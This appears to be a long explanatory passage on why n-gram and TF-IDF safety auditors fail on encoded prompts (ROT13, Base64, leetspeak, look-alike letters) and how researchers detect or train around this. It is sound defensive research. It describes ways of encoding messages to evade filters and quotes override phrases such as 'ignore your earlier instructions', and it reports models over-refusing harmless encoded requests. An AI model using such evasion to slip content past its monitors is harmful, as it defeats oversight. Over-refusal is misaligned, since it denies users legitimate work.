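Some auditors have no fixed vocabulary. They use feature hashing, a formula that assigns every possible n-gram to one of a set number of columns, by default about a million in scikit-learn. They therefore count unknown n-grams instead of ignoring them, but this doesn't restore the evidence. If training features occupy a fifth of the columns, about a fifth of the unknown n-grams will land on a weight learned from other n-grams. The rest land on columns with no learned weight, but they make the vector longer, which reduces the effect of the accidental matches.

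### What surrounding plain text can reveal

An auditor can still get evidence from a prompt that is only partly encoded. The earlier example "How long should I bake the oernq?" hides only "bread". In plain text, the question scores about 1.5 on the original five-feature baking auditor. With "bread" in ROT13, it scores about 1.2, well above the threshold of 0. When "bread" drops out, length normalisation increases the values of the features that still match.

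If the whole message is encoded, only the wrapper is readable, so the total score is close to the score of the wrapper alone. When harmful and harmless messages have the same wrapper, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests, they all score close to that constant rather than the intercept, and the wrapper can't separate them.

Wrappers can help separate the two groups if people write different ones for different purposes. "Decode this and ignore your earlier instructions" contains the kind of phrase that Corll's improved detector learned to weight. The auditor would be right to flag it as an attempted injection, whatever the encoded part contains. It would pass the same encoded message inside "What does this string mean?" unless those words also had weights that marked them as suspicious.

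The weights can also mislead. In Luo and Gowda's detector, which screened model answers, "the following" counted towards "jailbreak". A prompt auditor with a similar weight would score "Decode the following" as more suspicious than "Decode this", even if the text after it were a bread recipe.

Gröndahl and colleagues added between 10 and 50 common English words to the end of hateful comments, leaving the original message fully readable. The F1 of a logistic regression on character n-grams fell from 0.75 to 0.48. Character features gave no protection because the added words matched the vocabulary just as the hateful ones did. The effect should be stronger for an encoded message, since almost all the matches come from the plain text around it.

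### What experiments have found

Gröndahl and colleagues removed all spaces from hateful comments, which directly tests the constant-score argument for word features because each comment becomes a single long word that the classifier has never seen. The F1 scores of five word-based classifiers fell from 0.43–0.76 to 0.00–0.01, although the letters and their order were unchanged and a person could still read the comments with some effort. The scores of two character-based classifiers fell from 0.75 to 0.54 and 0.56. The researchers suggest that the character-based classifiers lost the n-grams that include a space, which mark where words begin and end.

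Leetspeak lowered the F1 of a logistic regression on word n-grams from 0.50 to 0.04, and the F1 of one on character n-grams from 0.75 to 0.61. Swapping two letters in the middle of words instead lowered the word model's F1 to 0.30 and the character model's to 0.60. This fits the survival formula, which gives character n-grams a clear advantage as long as some letters stay the same. However, the data may explain part of the gap, because the word model was trained on tweets in three classes and the character model on Wikipedia comments in two.

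*Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026) shows how steep the decline can be for word features used to detect smishing, which is phishing by text message. Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues combined two collections of English and Swahili messages into a set of 27,037, of which 356 were malicious. They trained a random forest and XGBoost, a gradient-boosted tree program, on TF-IDF features. They also trained a neural network that reads the message as a sequence of words. They then had Google's Gemini rewrite messages with look-alike letters, invisible characters or deliberate misspellings at three levels of intensity.

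Their measure is the relative drop in F1, which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if F1 falls to zero.

| Classifier | F1 on clean text | Drop at low intensity | Drop at medium intensity | Drop at high intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (TF-IDF) | 0.941 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| XGBoost (TF-IDF) | 0.895 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Neural network | 0.897 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.49 |

The two tree models failed almost completely at high intensity, but they did not use character n-grams. Chiuseni and colleagues describe their features as a bag of words and attribute the failure to TF-IDF treating each word as a single unit. They suggest character n-grams as a possible defence against altered spacing, but leave all their proposed defences for future work. The rewriting also altered the messages only partially and kept them readable. The study therefore supports the claim about word features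 but provides no direct evidence about character features or full encodings.

The survival formula would predict the sharp decline between low and high intensity for messages with several telltale words. Suppose a message contains five such words of eight letters each, and one intact word is enough to trigger a flag. With 10% of characters changed, the chance that at least one word survives is 94%. With 30% changed it is 26%, and with 50% changed it is 2%. The study's intensity levels don't correspond to known values of p, so the formula explains the general shape of the decline but not the exact figures.

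Those figures are also less precise than they look, because the test set contained only about 71 malicious messages. A classifier that caught one of them and raised no false alarms would have an F1 of 0.028. XGBoost's F1 at high intensity was only 0.011, so it must have raised false alarms, unless the figure is an average over several runs.

The neural network's smaller drop is harder to interpret. Like the tree models, it depends on whole words, so it should be equally unable to recognize a misspelled word. Chiuseni and colleagues think it recovers some meaning from the remaining words, but they did not test this. It could also have learned to treat unknown words as suspicious, the reverse of what Gröndahl and colleagues saw in their network.

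The TF-IDF classifier in *Hiding in Plain Floats* (2026) detected every attack written in prose but none of those encoded from beginning to end. The highest score for a fully encoded attack was 0.225 on a scale from 0 to 1.

No published study appears to have compared the same auditor trained with and without character n-grams on fully encoded text. The lexical auditor in *PIDS-Bench* uses only word features. *Baszta* (2026) combines word 1–2-grams and character 3–5-grams in a safety classifier for Polish, which scored 0.868 on validation data, against 0.911 for a fine-tuned neural network. The 0.868 is for both kinds of feature together, so it doesn't show how much the character n-grams contributed.

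A direct comparison would need two auditors, one using word n-grams and one using character n-grams, with the same training data and learning method. Researchers would test both on plain, partly altered and fully encoded versions of the same texts, with identical wrappers and with harmful and harmless messages matched for length. N-gram counts suggest that the character auditor would lose less performance on the partly altered texts, and that both would have an AUROC near 0.5 on ROT13 and Base64. The character auditor's AUROC might be slightly further from 0.5, in either direction, because it has more short features that can match by accident.

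## Detecting that text is encoded is different from detecting harm

A lexical auditor may be able to recognize that two strings are Base64 without being able to distinguish the harmful one from the harmless one. Encoding detection means deciding whether a text is encoded, regardless of its content, and it is often easy because simple counts of characters are enough to identify many encodings. Content detection means deciding whether the message is harmful, whether or not it is encoded. If the harmful texts in a test are encoded and the harmless ones aren't, an auditor that has learned only to detect encoding can appear to be good at detecting harm.

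### What character statistics reveal

ROT13 changes every letter but not how unevenly a text uses its letters. In "bake the bread", one letter occurs three times, two occur twice and five occur once. The same is true of the ROT13 version, "onxr gur oernq", in which r replaces e. Any one-to-one letter substitution leaves this sorted list of counts (3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged.

The index of coincidence reduces the list to one number, the chance that two letters picked at random from the text are the same:

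IC = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here nᵢ is the number of times letter i occurs and N is the total number of letters. For "bake the bread", the index is (6 + 2 + 2) / (12 × 11), or 0.076, both before and after ROT13. The American cryptanalyst William Friedman introduced the measure in the 1920s, in work now available as *The Index of Coincidence and Its Applications in Cryptanalysis*. The University of Southampton's teaching page *Index of Coincidence* gives typical values of 0.0667 for English and 0.0385 for random letters.

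The index is less reliable on short texts. *The Distribution of the Inner Coincidence Index*, by Klaus Pommerening, compared 2,000 pieces of a novel, each 100 letters long, with random strings. Practically all the English pieces reached a threshold that only 5% of the random strings reached. With pieces of 26 letters, only about half reached the corresponding threshold.

An index of coincidence near 0.067 suggests that a text is either English or English with its letters substituted, but it can't be used to distinguish the two. To detect ROT13, a program has to check which letters are common. The most common letter is usually e in ordinary English and r in ROT13. Reversing a text doesn't change its letter frequencies, so to detect reversal the program has to check letter order, such as whether "ht" is more common than "th".

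Entropy is another measure of unevenness. In bits per character, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the text made up of character i. It is highest when all characters are equally common. People often treat high entropy as the mark of an encoded string, but some encodings lower it.

| Form of "bake the bread" | Length | Characters the form can use | Entropy (bits per character) |
|---|---|---|---|
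| Plain text | 14 | Letters and spaces | 3.04 |
| ROT13 | 14 | Letters and spaces | 3.04 |
| Reversed | 14 | Letters and spaces | 3.04 |
| Hexadecimal | 28 | 0–9 and a–f | 2.75 |
| Binary (no spaces) | 112 | 0 and 1 | 0.97 |
| Base64 | 20 | 64 symbols, plus "=" | 4.08 |

For the last three encodings, the alphabet and the length are better clues than entropy. A long string of only 0s and 1s is unlikely to be prose, and the length of a padded Base64 string is always a multiple of four.

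High entropy doesn't prove that a string is encoded or encrypted. *Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data* (2021) measured the entropy of 10,000 file fragments and found that the ranges for zip, rar, jpeg and mp3 files overlapped with the range for encrypted data. Compression removes repeated patterns, which leaves data that looks random. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026), a program that searches source code for leaked passwords flagged a constant that lists the characters allowed unescaped in web addresses. The string contains no message, but each of its 66 characters occurs once, so it has the highest entropy its length permits, about 6 bits per character.

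None of these statistics measures what a message is about. "Bread", "knife" and "train" each have five different letters, so they have the same sorted counts, index and entropy. "Sweep the hall" and "bake the bread" both have 14 characters, so their Base64 forms both have 20 symbols and end in "=". Longer English texts on different subjects differ slightly in their letter counts, but these measures mostly reflect the language and the encoding. *ACTS* (2026), a benchmark for identifying ciphers, computes 25 to 30 such statistics per text and trains classifiers on them to name the cipher, which can be a first step towards decoding.

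Length is the statistic most likely to be mistaken for content, as happened with the probes Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained on two content filters.

### Counting characters per token

*Broken-Token*, by Shaked Zychlinski and Yuval Kainan, proposes a filter that detects encodings without a separate rule for each. It uses the tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces (tokens) before a language model reads it. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes during training and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighboring pieces in a large body of text. Common words end up as one token. Encoded words are rare in the training text, so the tokenizer represents them with several short tokens.

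The filter divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and flags the prompt if the result is below a threshold, which is 2.92 for GPT-4o's tokenizer. One of the paper's examples is a 613-character passage from a speech by Martin Luther King. The tokenizer cuts the original into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar shift of three letters, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token, so the filter flags it.

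For the main test, Zychlinski and Kainan collected 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets, on subjects from science to the video game Dota 2. They encoded each prompt in five ways, which gave about 120,000 texts in all. They chose the best threshold for each of four tokenizers.

| Tokenizer | Tokens in vocabulary | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy, reversed text | Accuracy, each of Base64, Caesar, leetspeak and binary |
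|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 151,000 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,000 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 262,000 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% |

They report no separate test set, but a single threshold fitted to this many texts can hardly have inflated the results much.

A given tokenizer had the same accuracy on four very different encodings, probably because the filter caught virtually every text in those encodings and the errors were plain prompts with unusually short tokens. If so, an accuracy of 99.6% on equal numbers of plain and encoded prompts means that the filter flagged about 0.8% of the plain ones. The figure would be about 0.4% for Llama's tokenizer and about 1.2% for Gemma's.

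The filter worked on prompts as short as about three tokens. It also did better than perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. In tests with three small models, perplexity did not clearly separate plain from encoded prompts. Counting tokens also takes less computation, since the tokenizer has to run anyway.

The experiment measured only whether encoded text was detected. It used no harm labels, so detecting an encoded question about the planets counted as a success, just as detecting an encoded attack would have. It also didn't test prompts with only a few changed characters, and one digit in a long prompt would barely move the average.

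A short encoded passage inside a long plain prompt would also leave the average high. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest sliding a small window along the prompt and applying the threshold at each position. They show one example with a five-token window but give no accuracy for mixed prompts. A 200-token prompt has 196 such windows, and a surname, order number or web address in any of them could trigger a false alarm.

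The filter's most serious limit is that it could not reliably tell ordinary Chinese and Arabic from encoded English, because tokenizers also cut these scripts into short pieces. *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias* (2025) found averages of 2.61 characters per token for languages in Latin script, 1.28 for Arabic script and 0.99 for Devanagari, which Hindi uses. Even the Latin average is below all four thresholds in the table. These averages depend on the tokenizer and the languages sampled, so the filter would not necessarily flag most French or Spanish.

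*M-GATE* (2026) reports that close European languages need about 1.1 times as many tokens per character as English, while Chinese, Japanese and Korean need about 2.5 to 4.7 times as many. If English averages 4.8 characters per token, as in the King passage, any language that needs more than about 1.6 times as many tokens will fall below GPT-4o's threshold. The multiplier can vary greatly between tokenizers. For the languages that need the most tokens, such as Tigrinya, it was at most 3.4 with Google's tokenizer but 10 to 13 with Mistral's and NVIDIA's.

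As a remedy, Zychlinski and Kainan add the older GPT-2 tokenizer, which usually splits a Chinese character into byte fragments. Each fragment produces at least one character when decoded separately, so the fragments add up to more characters than the original text. For example, a three-character Chinese greeting takes six tokens. For letters and digits, the total exactly matches the original length. The filter can therefore recognize a non-Latin script and exempt it, but it then cannot tell ordinary Chinese from encoded Chinese, a case that Zychlinski and Kainan leave aside.

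### When the auditor reads the encoding instead of the attack

Encoding detection misleads people who mistake it for detection of harmful content. In a clear example from web security, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, tested classifiers that screen requests to websites and pass suspicious ones to a slower, more careful check. One was a typical lexical classifier, a logistic regression on the TF-IDF values of 50,000 character 3–5-grams.

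They inserted known attack strings from seven families into recorded browsing traffic. In each test, they left one family out of training and set the threshold so that the auditor would escalate 5% of harmless requests. The auditor escalated 88% of cross-site scripting attacks, which plant a script in a web page, and 86% of command-execution attacks, which try to run commands on the server. In both cases it had not been trained on the family being tested, so it appeared to have learned something general about attacks.

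The auditor had mostly learned how punctuation was encoded. Web addresses can't contain every character directly, so browsers use percent-encoding, writing a space as %20, for example. The program that supplied the attacks also encoded characters that browsers usually leave alone. An opening parenthesis appeared as %28 in 0.2% of harmless requests, but in 67% to 100% of the attacks in four families, including these two. An auditor trained on some of the families could flag the others by giving "%28" a high weight.

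To check this, Kisielewicz and colleagues percent-decoded the values in all requests, including harmless ones, and refitted the auditor. It then escalated 15% of the cross-site scripting attacks and 14% of the command-execution attacks. Since it escalated about 5% of harmless requests by design, little of its apparent ability to detect these attacks remained.

After decoding, the refitted auditor still escalated 87% to 97% of a family's attacks when that family was in the training data, so decoding had not simply made the requests harder to read. Path traversal, a family of attacks that tries to reach files outside the permitted folder, is further evidence of the shortcut. None of its attack strings contained %28, and even before decoding, the auditor caught only 3% of them when the family was held out. Results for ModernBERT, a neural network, barely changed on the other two families after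 the same treatment, so not every classifier depended on the shortcut in the data.

Another of their controls removed the attack strings, leaving the classifier only the format of each request. In the original benchmark, every attack arrived in the same kind of request, and this classifier had an AUROC of 1.000. After the researchers inserted the attacks into ordinary requests, its AUROC was 0.496, no better than chance.

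These were attacks on websites, not harmful prose, and percent-encoding leaves most letters as they are. But the same error can occur with any encoding that is more common in one class. Suppose a test contains 100 harmful prompts in Base64 and 100 harmless ones in plain English. A program that scores every Base64 string 1 and everything else 0 has an AUROC of 1. If half the harmless prompts are also in Base64, its AUROC drops to 0.75, because it ranks half the pairs correctly and ties on the rest. On the Base64 prompts alone, its AUROC is 0.5. Luo and Gowda's detector of jailbroken answers had a similar flaw, but it relied on instructional style instead of an encoding.

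### Putting harmless text through the same encoding

The remedy is to encode harmless texts in the same way as harmful ones. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes filters for AI agents, pairs types of encoded attack with harmless counterparts. Its harmless Base64 example is a request to decode and display an encoded "Hello World". The risky example contains the instruction "decode and execute", so an auditor could separate this pair by the wrapper alone. A proper control needs the same wrapper for both.

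In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how much a test can miss without this control. They measured whether language models refuse requests, rather than whether an auditor flags them, but the same logic applies. They gave 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each request appeared in plain text, in plain text inside a wrapper that announced an encoding, and in look-alike letters inside that wrapper.

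The main measure is the harm gap, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the refusal rate for harmless ones. If a refusal counts as a flag, the harm gap is recall minus the false-positive rate.

| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Harm gap | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 0.82 | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
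| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 0.81 | 91% | 30% | 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 0.79 | 93% | 48% | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 0.37 | 91% | 63% | 0.28 |

A test with only harmful requests would show all four models to be about equally safe on encoded text, with refusal rates between 91% and 99%. Llama would score highest, even though it now refused harmless requests just as often. Mistral would seem to have become much safer because its refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 38% to 91%, but its refusal rate for harmless requests rose by a similar amount, from 1% to 63%.

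The wrapper alone can change how a model responds, even when the text inside it is plain. In a separate run, Llama refused 10% of harmless requests in plain text and 83% of the same requests when they were put in the wrapper with no letters changed. Qwen refused 11% and 12%, and its harm gap shrank only when the letters were changed too.

A test that uses only harmful requests can also miss an improvement. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested Tülu at three stages of its training. Between the first and the last, its refusal rate for encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Its harm gap on encoded text rose from 0.20 to 0.46 because it refused fewer harmless requests.

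The size of the effect varies with the encoding. With mathematical bold letters, Llama's harm gap was 0.18 instead of 0.00, and Qwen's was 0.77. None of the four models could read Base64 well enough for a meaningful comparison. The study shows that a model can refuse encoded harmful requests at a high rate without being able to tell them from harmless ones. It doesn't show that encoding always removes a model's ability to make this distinction, and it provides no evidence about much larger models.

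### Blocking everything encoded

A developer could block all encoded text, whether or not it is harmful. This policy needs only encoding detection, which takes little compute and is accurate for fully encoded English. It also stops harmful messages that an auditor couldn't have read. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge the argument that few legitimate users write in look-alike letters, but take no position on whether refusing such text is right.

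How often it is a mistake to block encoded text depends on what people use the system for. Suppose a coding assistant receives 10,000 prompts a day, of which 200 contain harmless encoded text and 5 contain harmful encoded text. A perfect encoding detector would block all 205, and about 98% of its blocks would be mistakes. If a bakery's customer-service bot also received 10,000 prompts a day, with 5 harmful encoded prompts but only 2 harmless ones, 2 of the 7 blocks would be mistakes. An imperfect detector that also flagged 0.8% of plain prompts would add about 80 mistakes a day on either system.

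A filter that blocked all text it flagged as encoded would block harmless prompts containing email attachments, access tokens, commit hashes and code. Unless the developer exempted those scripts, a filter based on characters per token could also block everything written in Chinese, Arabic or Hindi, making the product unusable for people writing in those languages.

*SkillGate* (2026) screens skill files, which contain instructions for AI coding agents, with fixed rules and then uses a language model to assess the suspicious ones. On 1,500 harmless files it raised 17 false alarms on average. About 13 of these were medium-severity warnings, mostly about Base64 in code examples and documentation. The language model had reviewed these files and still classified them as suspicious. Blocking every file that contains Base64 would have done worse, because it would also have blocked the files that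 the language model cleared. Since SkillGate grades severity, a medium-severity flag can instead produce a warning without stopping the user's work.

Invented test cases are a poor guide to how often harmless text will be flagged. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, the scanner that flagged the list of web-address characters had the worst precision of the tools compared on artificial examples, many of which were harmless Base64 strings. On 292,527 lines of real code from four projects, it had the lowest rate of findings, with ten in total. All ten were false alarms, but the entropy rule produced only one of them, the character list. Four projects, mostly in Python, can't establish a general rate, so a developer considering a block on encoded text would have to count how often it appears in the system's own harmless traffic.

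## Encodings seen in training and encodings that were not

An encoded text gets the default score only if the auditor has no weights for its n-grams. An auditor trained on text in the same encoding can have weights for the encoded forms and may then do very well. In the strongest example, from *PIDS-Bench*, a classifier that uses only whole words caught 96.5% of 405 obfuscated prompt injections, while PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B, two neural safety classifiers from Meta, caught 32.3% and 48.4%.

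### How a word-based auditor caught obfuscated attacks

Yusuf Khalid Shire and Sang-Chul Kim, who built the benchmark, trained the word-based auditor with logistic regression. The 405 attacks contained leetspeak keywords, look-alike letters or zero-width characters. Shire and Kim kept all versions of a source prompt in the same part of the data, so the auditor had not seen any version of these prompts in training, but it had seen all three kinds of obfuscation in other prompts. Shire and Kim therefore describe the test as measuring sensitivity to known changes, not robustness to new ones.

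Leetspeak with a fixed map spells a word the same way each time, so the new spellings recur. If "disregard" often appears as "d1sr3g4rd" in training, the auditor can learn a weight for that spelling as it would for any other word. A word needed to occur in only two training texts to be eligible for the vocabulary, so even uncommon spellings could qualify. The leetspeak also changed only keywords and left the surrounding words readable.

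| Detector | Attacks caught, general test set | Obfuscated attacks caught | Harmless security-related prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, words and word pairs | about 97.6% | 96.5% | 40.9% |
| ProtectAI, default threshold (0.5) | 85.8% | 90.6% | 21.6% |
| ProtectAI, tuned threshold (0.002) | 91.3% | 96.5% | 32.2% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 36.9% | 32.3% | 15.1% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42.0% | 48.4% | 18.0% |

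Shire and Kim report the auditor's F1 and false-positive rate but not its recall, so the 97.6% is calculated from those two figures. ProtectAI is a neural injection detector that they did not train on their data. It caught a larger share of the obfuscated attacks than of attacks in general, so the obfuscated ones were apparently not very hard to recognize.

PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard missed most attacks whether or not they were obfuscated, and Llama Guard did slightly better on the obfuscated ones. Both were built to do more than detect injections. Their low detection rates are evidence that general safety training transfers poorly to this task, but not that obfuscation caused the misses.

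The thresholds also differ. Shire and Kim fitted the TF-IDF auditor to their own data, where tuning would have moved its threshold only from 0.5 to 0.518. They ran the outside detectors at their default settings. Lowering ProtectAI's threshold raised its recall on obfuscated attacks to 96.5%, equal to the auditor's. They could not try this with the two Meta models, which returned verdicts without usable scores. They warn against comparing recall or false-positive rates across the groups.

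The auditor's high recall came with many false alarms. It flagged 5.1% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 40.9% of 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security and system prompts. It flagged 46.2% of the 872 of these that came from public collections. No threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher brought that figure below 24.1%. The auditor had learned large weights for "disregard", "instructions" and "hidden", which also occur in legitimate discussions. It gave a probability of 0.717 to a question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky.

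All 405 obfuscated prompts were attacks, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the auditor would flag harmless leetspeak. If the training set contained few harmless prompts with zero-width characters, the auditor could have caught attacks just by detecting the broken words. Some of the 96.5% may therefore come from detecting the encoding rather than the harmful content.

A similar doubt applies to the benchmark's "encoded attack" category, which also appeared in training. The category covers Base64, ROT13 and Unicode substitution. Two fine-tuned neural detectors caught at least 99.9% of its 145 test prompts on average. Shire and Kim treat this as an upper bound because the same language model paraphrased attacks for both the training and test sets.

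### Retraining on a fixed letter table

ROT13 renames every n-gram without changing how often it occurs. The word "the" becomes "gur", so "gur" occurs in as many ROT13 texts as "the" did in the originals. If a developer encodes the whole training set in ROT13 and retrains the auditor, only the feature names change. Every count, idf factor and normalised value stays the same, so logistic regression finds the same weights as before.

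The retrained baking auditor would have a weight of 2.0 for "oernq" and 3.0 for "onxr", the encoded forms of "bread" and "bake". It would give "Onxr gur oernq, gura fyvpr gur oernq" a score of 1.1, the same as the plain sentence. An auditor retrained this way can do as well on ROT13 as the original did on plaintext.

The argument covers word n-grams as well as character n-grams, because ROT13 does not change spaces or punctuation. It does not hold if the program treats particular words differently, such as by discarding "the" and other words on a fixed list of common words. Leetspeak is nearly a renaming, but it merges some features, since a 3 in the encoded text can stand for either the letter e or the digit.

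A developer would normally want one auditor for both plain and encoded text, but handling both reduces its accuracy somewhat. "Vat" is part of "private" in plain English and encodes "ing" in ROT13, but the auditor has only one weight for it. The encoded features also take up vocabulary space. If a developer divided Corll's cap of 15,000 features equally among plain English and the 25 alphabet shifts, each would get about 577.

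### The three alignments of Base64

Base64 encodes text in groups of three bytes rather than letter by letter, so a word's encoding depends on which of the three positions in a group it starts at. In ordinary English text each character takes one byte, so the number of characters before the word determines that position.

| Message | Characters before "password" | Base64 | Part that depends only on "password" |
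|---|---|---|---|
| my password | 3 | bXkgcGFzc3dvcmQ= | cGFzc3dvcm |
| the password | 4 | dGhlIHBhc3N3b3Jk | Bhc3N3b3Jk |
| a password | 2 | YSBwYXNzd29yZA== | wYXNzd29yZ |

The word "password" has 64 bits, which fill ten whole Base64 symbols and leave four bits over. The leftover bits share a symbol with a neighboring character, or with the filler at the end, so that symbol can vary. The ten whole symbols are the same for a given position. With 30 characters before the word, they are "cGFzc3dvcm", the same as at the start of a text, because 30 is divisible by three.

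A character n-gram auditor can learn all three strings. Together they contain 63 different 3–5-grams, compared with 15 in the plain word. If the three positions are equally common, each string appears in a third of the training texts that contain "password", so the auditor needs roughly three times as many examples to learn the word equally well. Lowercasing doesn't stop the auditor from learning the strings, because it changes the training and test texts in the same way.

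Base64 n-grams also cover less text than plain-text n-grams of the same length. Five Base64 symbols hold 30 bits, which is less than four letters, so it takes about seven symbols to cover as much text as a plain 5-gram. Hexadecimal has no alignment problem, but it needs ten symbols to cover five letters.

Word features don't help with Base64. The encoded message has no spaces, so most of it becomes one or a few very long words that are unlikely to recur in another message. A word-based auditor like the one in *PIDS-Bench* could learn recurring ROT13 words, but with Base64 it could usually learn only from the text around the encoded message. Character n-grams have a clear advantage here, but only if the classifier has been trained on the encoding.

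### New tables and chained encodings

The weights learned for one letter table don't carry over to another. "Bread" is "oernq" in ROT13 but "euhdg" under an alphabet shift of 3. An auditor trained on ROT13 has no weight for "euhdg", and its other weights can be wrong for the new encoding. It learned "gur" as the encoded form of "the", but under a shift of 3 the same trigram stands for "dro", as in "drop".

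A developer could include all 25 alphabet shifts in training, but not all of the roughly 4 × 10²⁶ general letter tables (26!, the number of ways to order 26 letters). "Bread" has five different letters, which a table can turn into any of 26 × 25 × 24 × 23 × 22 = 7,893,600 strings. If the sender picks a table at random, the chance that "bread" becomes "oernq", its ROT13 form, is one in 7.9 million. Even for a trigram such as "the", the chance of getting the ROT13 form is one in 15,600.

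Chaining encodings adds more forms. Ten encodings give 100 ordered pairs and 1,000 ordered triples, although some are equivalent to a single encoding. For example, "password" in ROT13 and then Base64 is "Y25mZmpiZXE=", which shares no trigrams with any of the three strings in the table. An auditor trained separately on ROT13 and Base64 would therefore have no weights for the combination. Applying Base64 twice gives a word nine possible alignments, because each layer multiplies the number by three.

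*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a guard, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters fine-tuned to label text safe or unsafe. It handles Russian typed with the keyboard set to English, which turns "Привет" ("hello") into "ghbdtn". The letter table used for training converted certain Cyrillic letters into punctuation, but the table used for testing left five of them unchanged. The guard missed 67.5% of harmful requests encoded with the test table. After the researchers aligned the tables and rebalanced the obfuscated training data, it missed 12.5%.

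Because they changed both things, Oblakov and colleagues claim only to have shown the direction of the effect. The mismatch alone looks too small to explain it, at least for a lexical auditor. The five letters make up about 4% of ordinary Russian text, so by the survival formula about 88% of trigrams would have stayed unchanged. The rebalancing may explain much of the effect, or the neural guard may be more sensitive to such changes than n-gram counts are.

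### Encoding both harmful and harmless texts

Developers can augment their training data with encoded copies of the texts. If they encode only the harmful texts, the classifier learns to treat the encoding as a sign of harm. Suppose a training set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts, and a developer adds Base64 copies of 200 harmful ones. The string "dGhl", which encodes "the" at one of three byte alignments, then occurs almost only in harmful texts and gets a weight toward "harmful". The classifier will tend to flag a Base64 bread recipe because it contains the word "the".

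If the developer also encodes 200 harmless texts, "dGhl" becomes about equally common in both groups, and its weight falls towards zero. Only strings that encode words more common in one group keep large weights, just as in plain text. This works only if the same share of each group is encoded. If the developer encoded 200 of 1,000 harmful texts and 200 of 10,000 harmless ones, Base64 would still be a sign of harm.

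*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, applies this principle on a large scale. It describes two small language models, with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned to classify prompts. The company generated most of the training data with language models and paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that had the same topic and similar vocabulary but a different intent. It then applied the same wrappers and rewritings to both prompts in a pair, so that the models could not infer the label from a role-play frame or a block of code.

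The rewritings include Base64, hexadecimal, ROT-style ciphers, look-alike letters and reversed text. The company drew its 1,259,451 final records from a pool in which 210,396 records had at least one rewriting. That count includes milder changes, such as altered capitalization and JSON formatting, so it doesn't show how many texts were fully encoded. The stated purpose is to familiarize the model with common obfuscations, not "to teach arbitrary decoding". Encoded records also bypassed one quality check, because the language model that checked labels couldn't decode them.

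The smaller HaloGuard model averaged an F1 of 90.9 out of 100 across seven safety benchmarks, higher than any other open guard in the comparison. The report doesn't break the results down by encoding, so this score isn't evidence that the model can judge Base64 or ROT13 text.

*HaloGuard 1.0* shows the effect of unbalanced training data, though with languages rather than encodings. In an early design, the company translated only harmful prompts, and the classifier flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence. After the company translated harmless prompts too, the smaller model still flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indian languages, compared with 22.1% in English. Only 28.7% of the training records in those languages were harmful, compared with 45.4% of the English ones, so an excess of harmful examples can't be the cause. The company blames thin coverage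 of these languages.

Oblakov and colleagues also rewrote both harmful and harmless texts. They used eight kinds of rewriting in training, including leetspeak and the keyboard swap but not Base64. Their test applied eight kinds, five of them also used in training, to 450 harmless and 345 harmful Russian requests.

| Version of the requests | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1% | 5.3% |
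| All eight rewritings together | 12.3% | 13.9% |
| Keyboard swap only (seen in training) | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| Informal rewriting only (not seen in training) | 30.7% | not stated |

The guard still caught most harmful requests after rewriting, but missed harm and false alarms both more than doubled. Over six rounds of adding data and one change to the training objective, changes that reduced one kind of error on rewritten text tended to increase the other. Oblakov and colleagues kept the model's size fixed, so they can't tell whether better data or a larger model would help. The guard did worst at catching harm in the informal rewriting, which it had not seen in training, but that rewriting changed the wording and did not encode the text. The training data included leetspeak and zero-width characters, but the test did not.

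### Testing on a held-out encoding

To test whether an auditor can handle an encoding it has never seen, a developer has to keep that encoding out of every step before the final test. *PIDS-Bench* held out messages but not types of obfuscation, and Shire and Kim list obfuscation absent from training as an open question. The developer would train the auditor on plain text and, for example, ROT13 and hexadecimal, then use Base64 only in the final test. The developer would repeat the process with each encoding held out in turn, since a good result on one could be luck.

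*When Benchmarks Lie* applies the same design to datasets, holding out one at a time to test detectors of malicious prompts. It found that 28% of the most influential features in its classifier were shortcuts that depended on which datasets were used for training. A classifier trained on several encodings could likewise depend on features that help only with those encodings.

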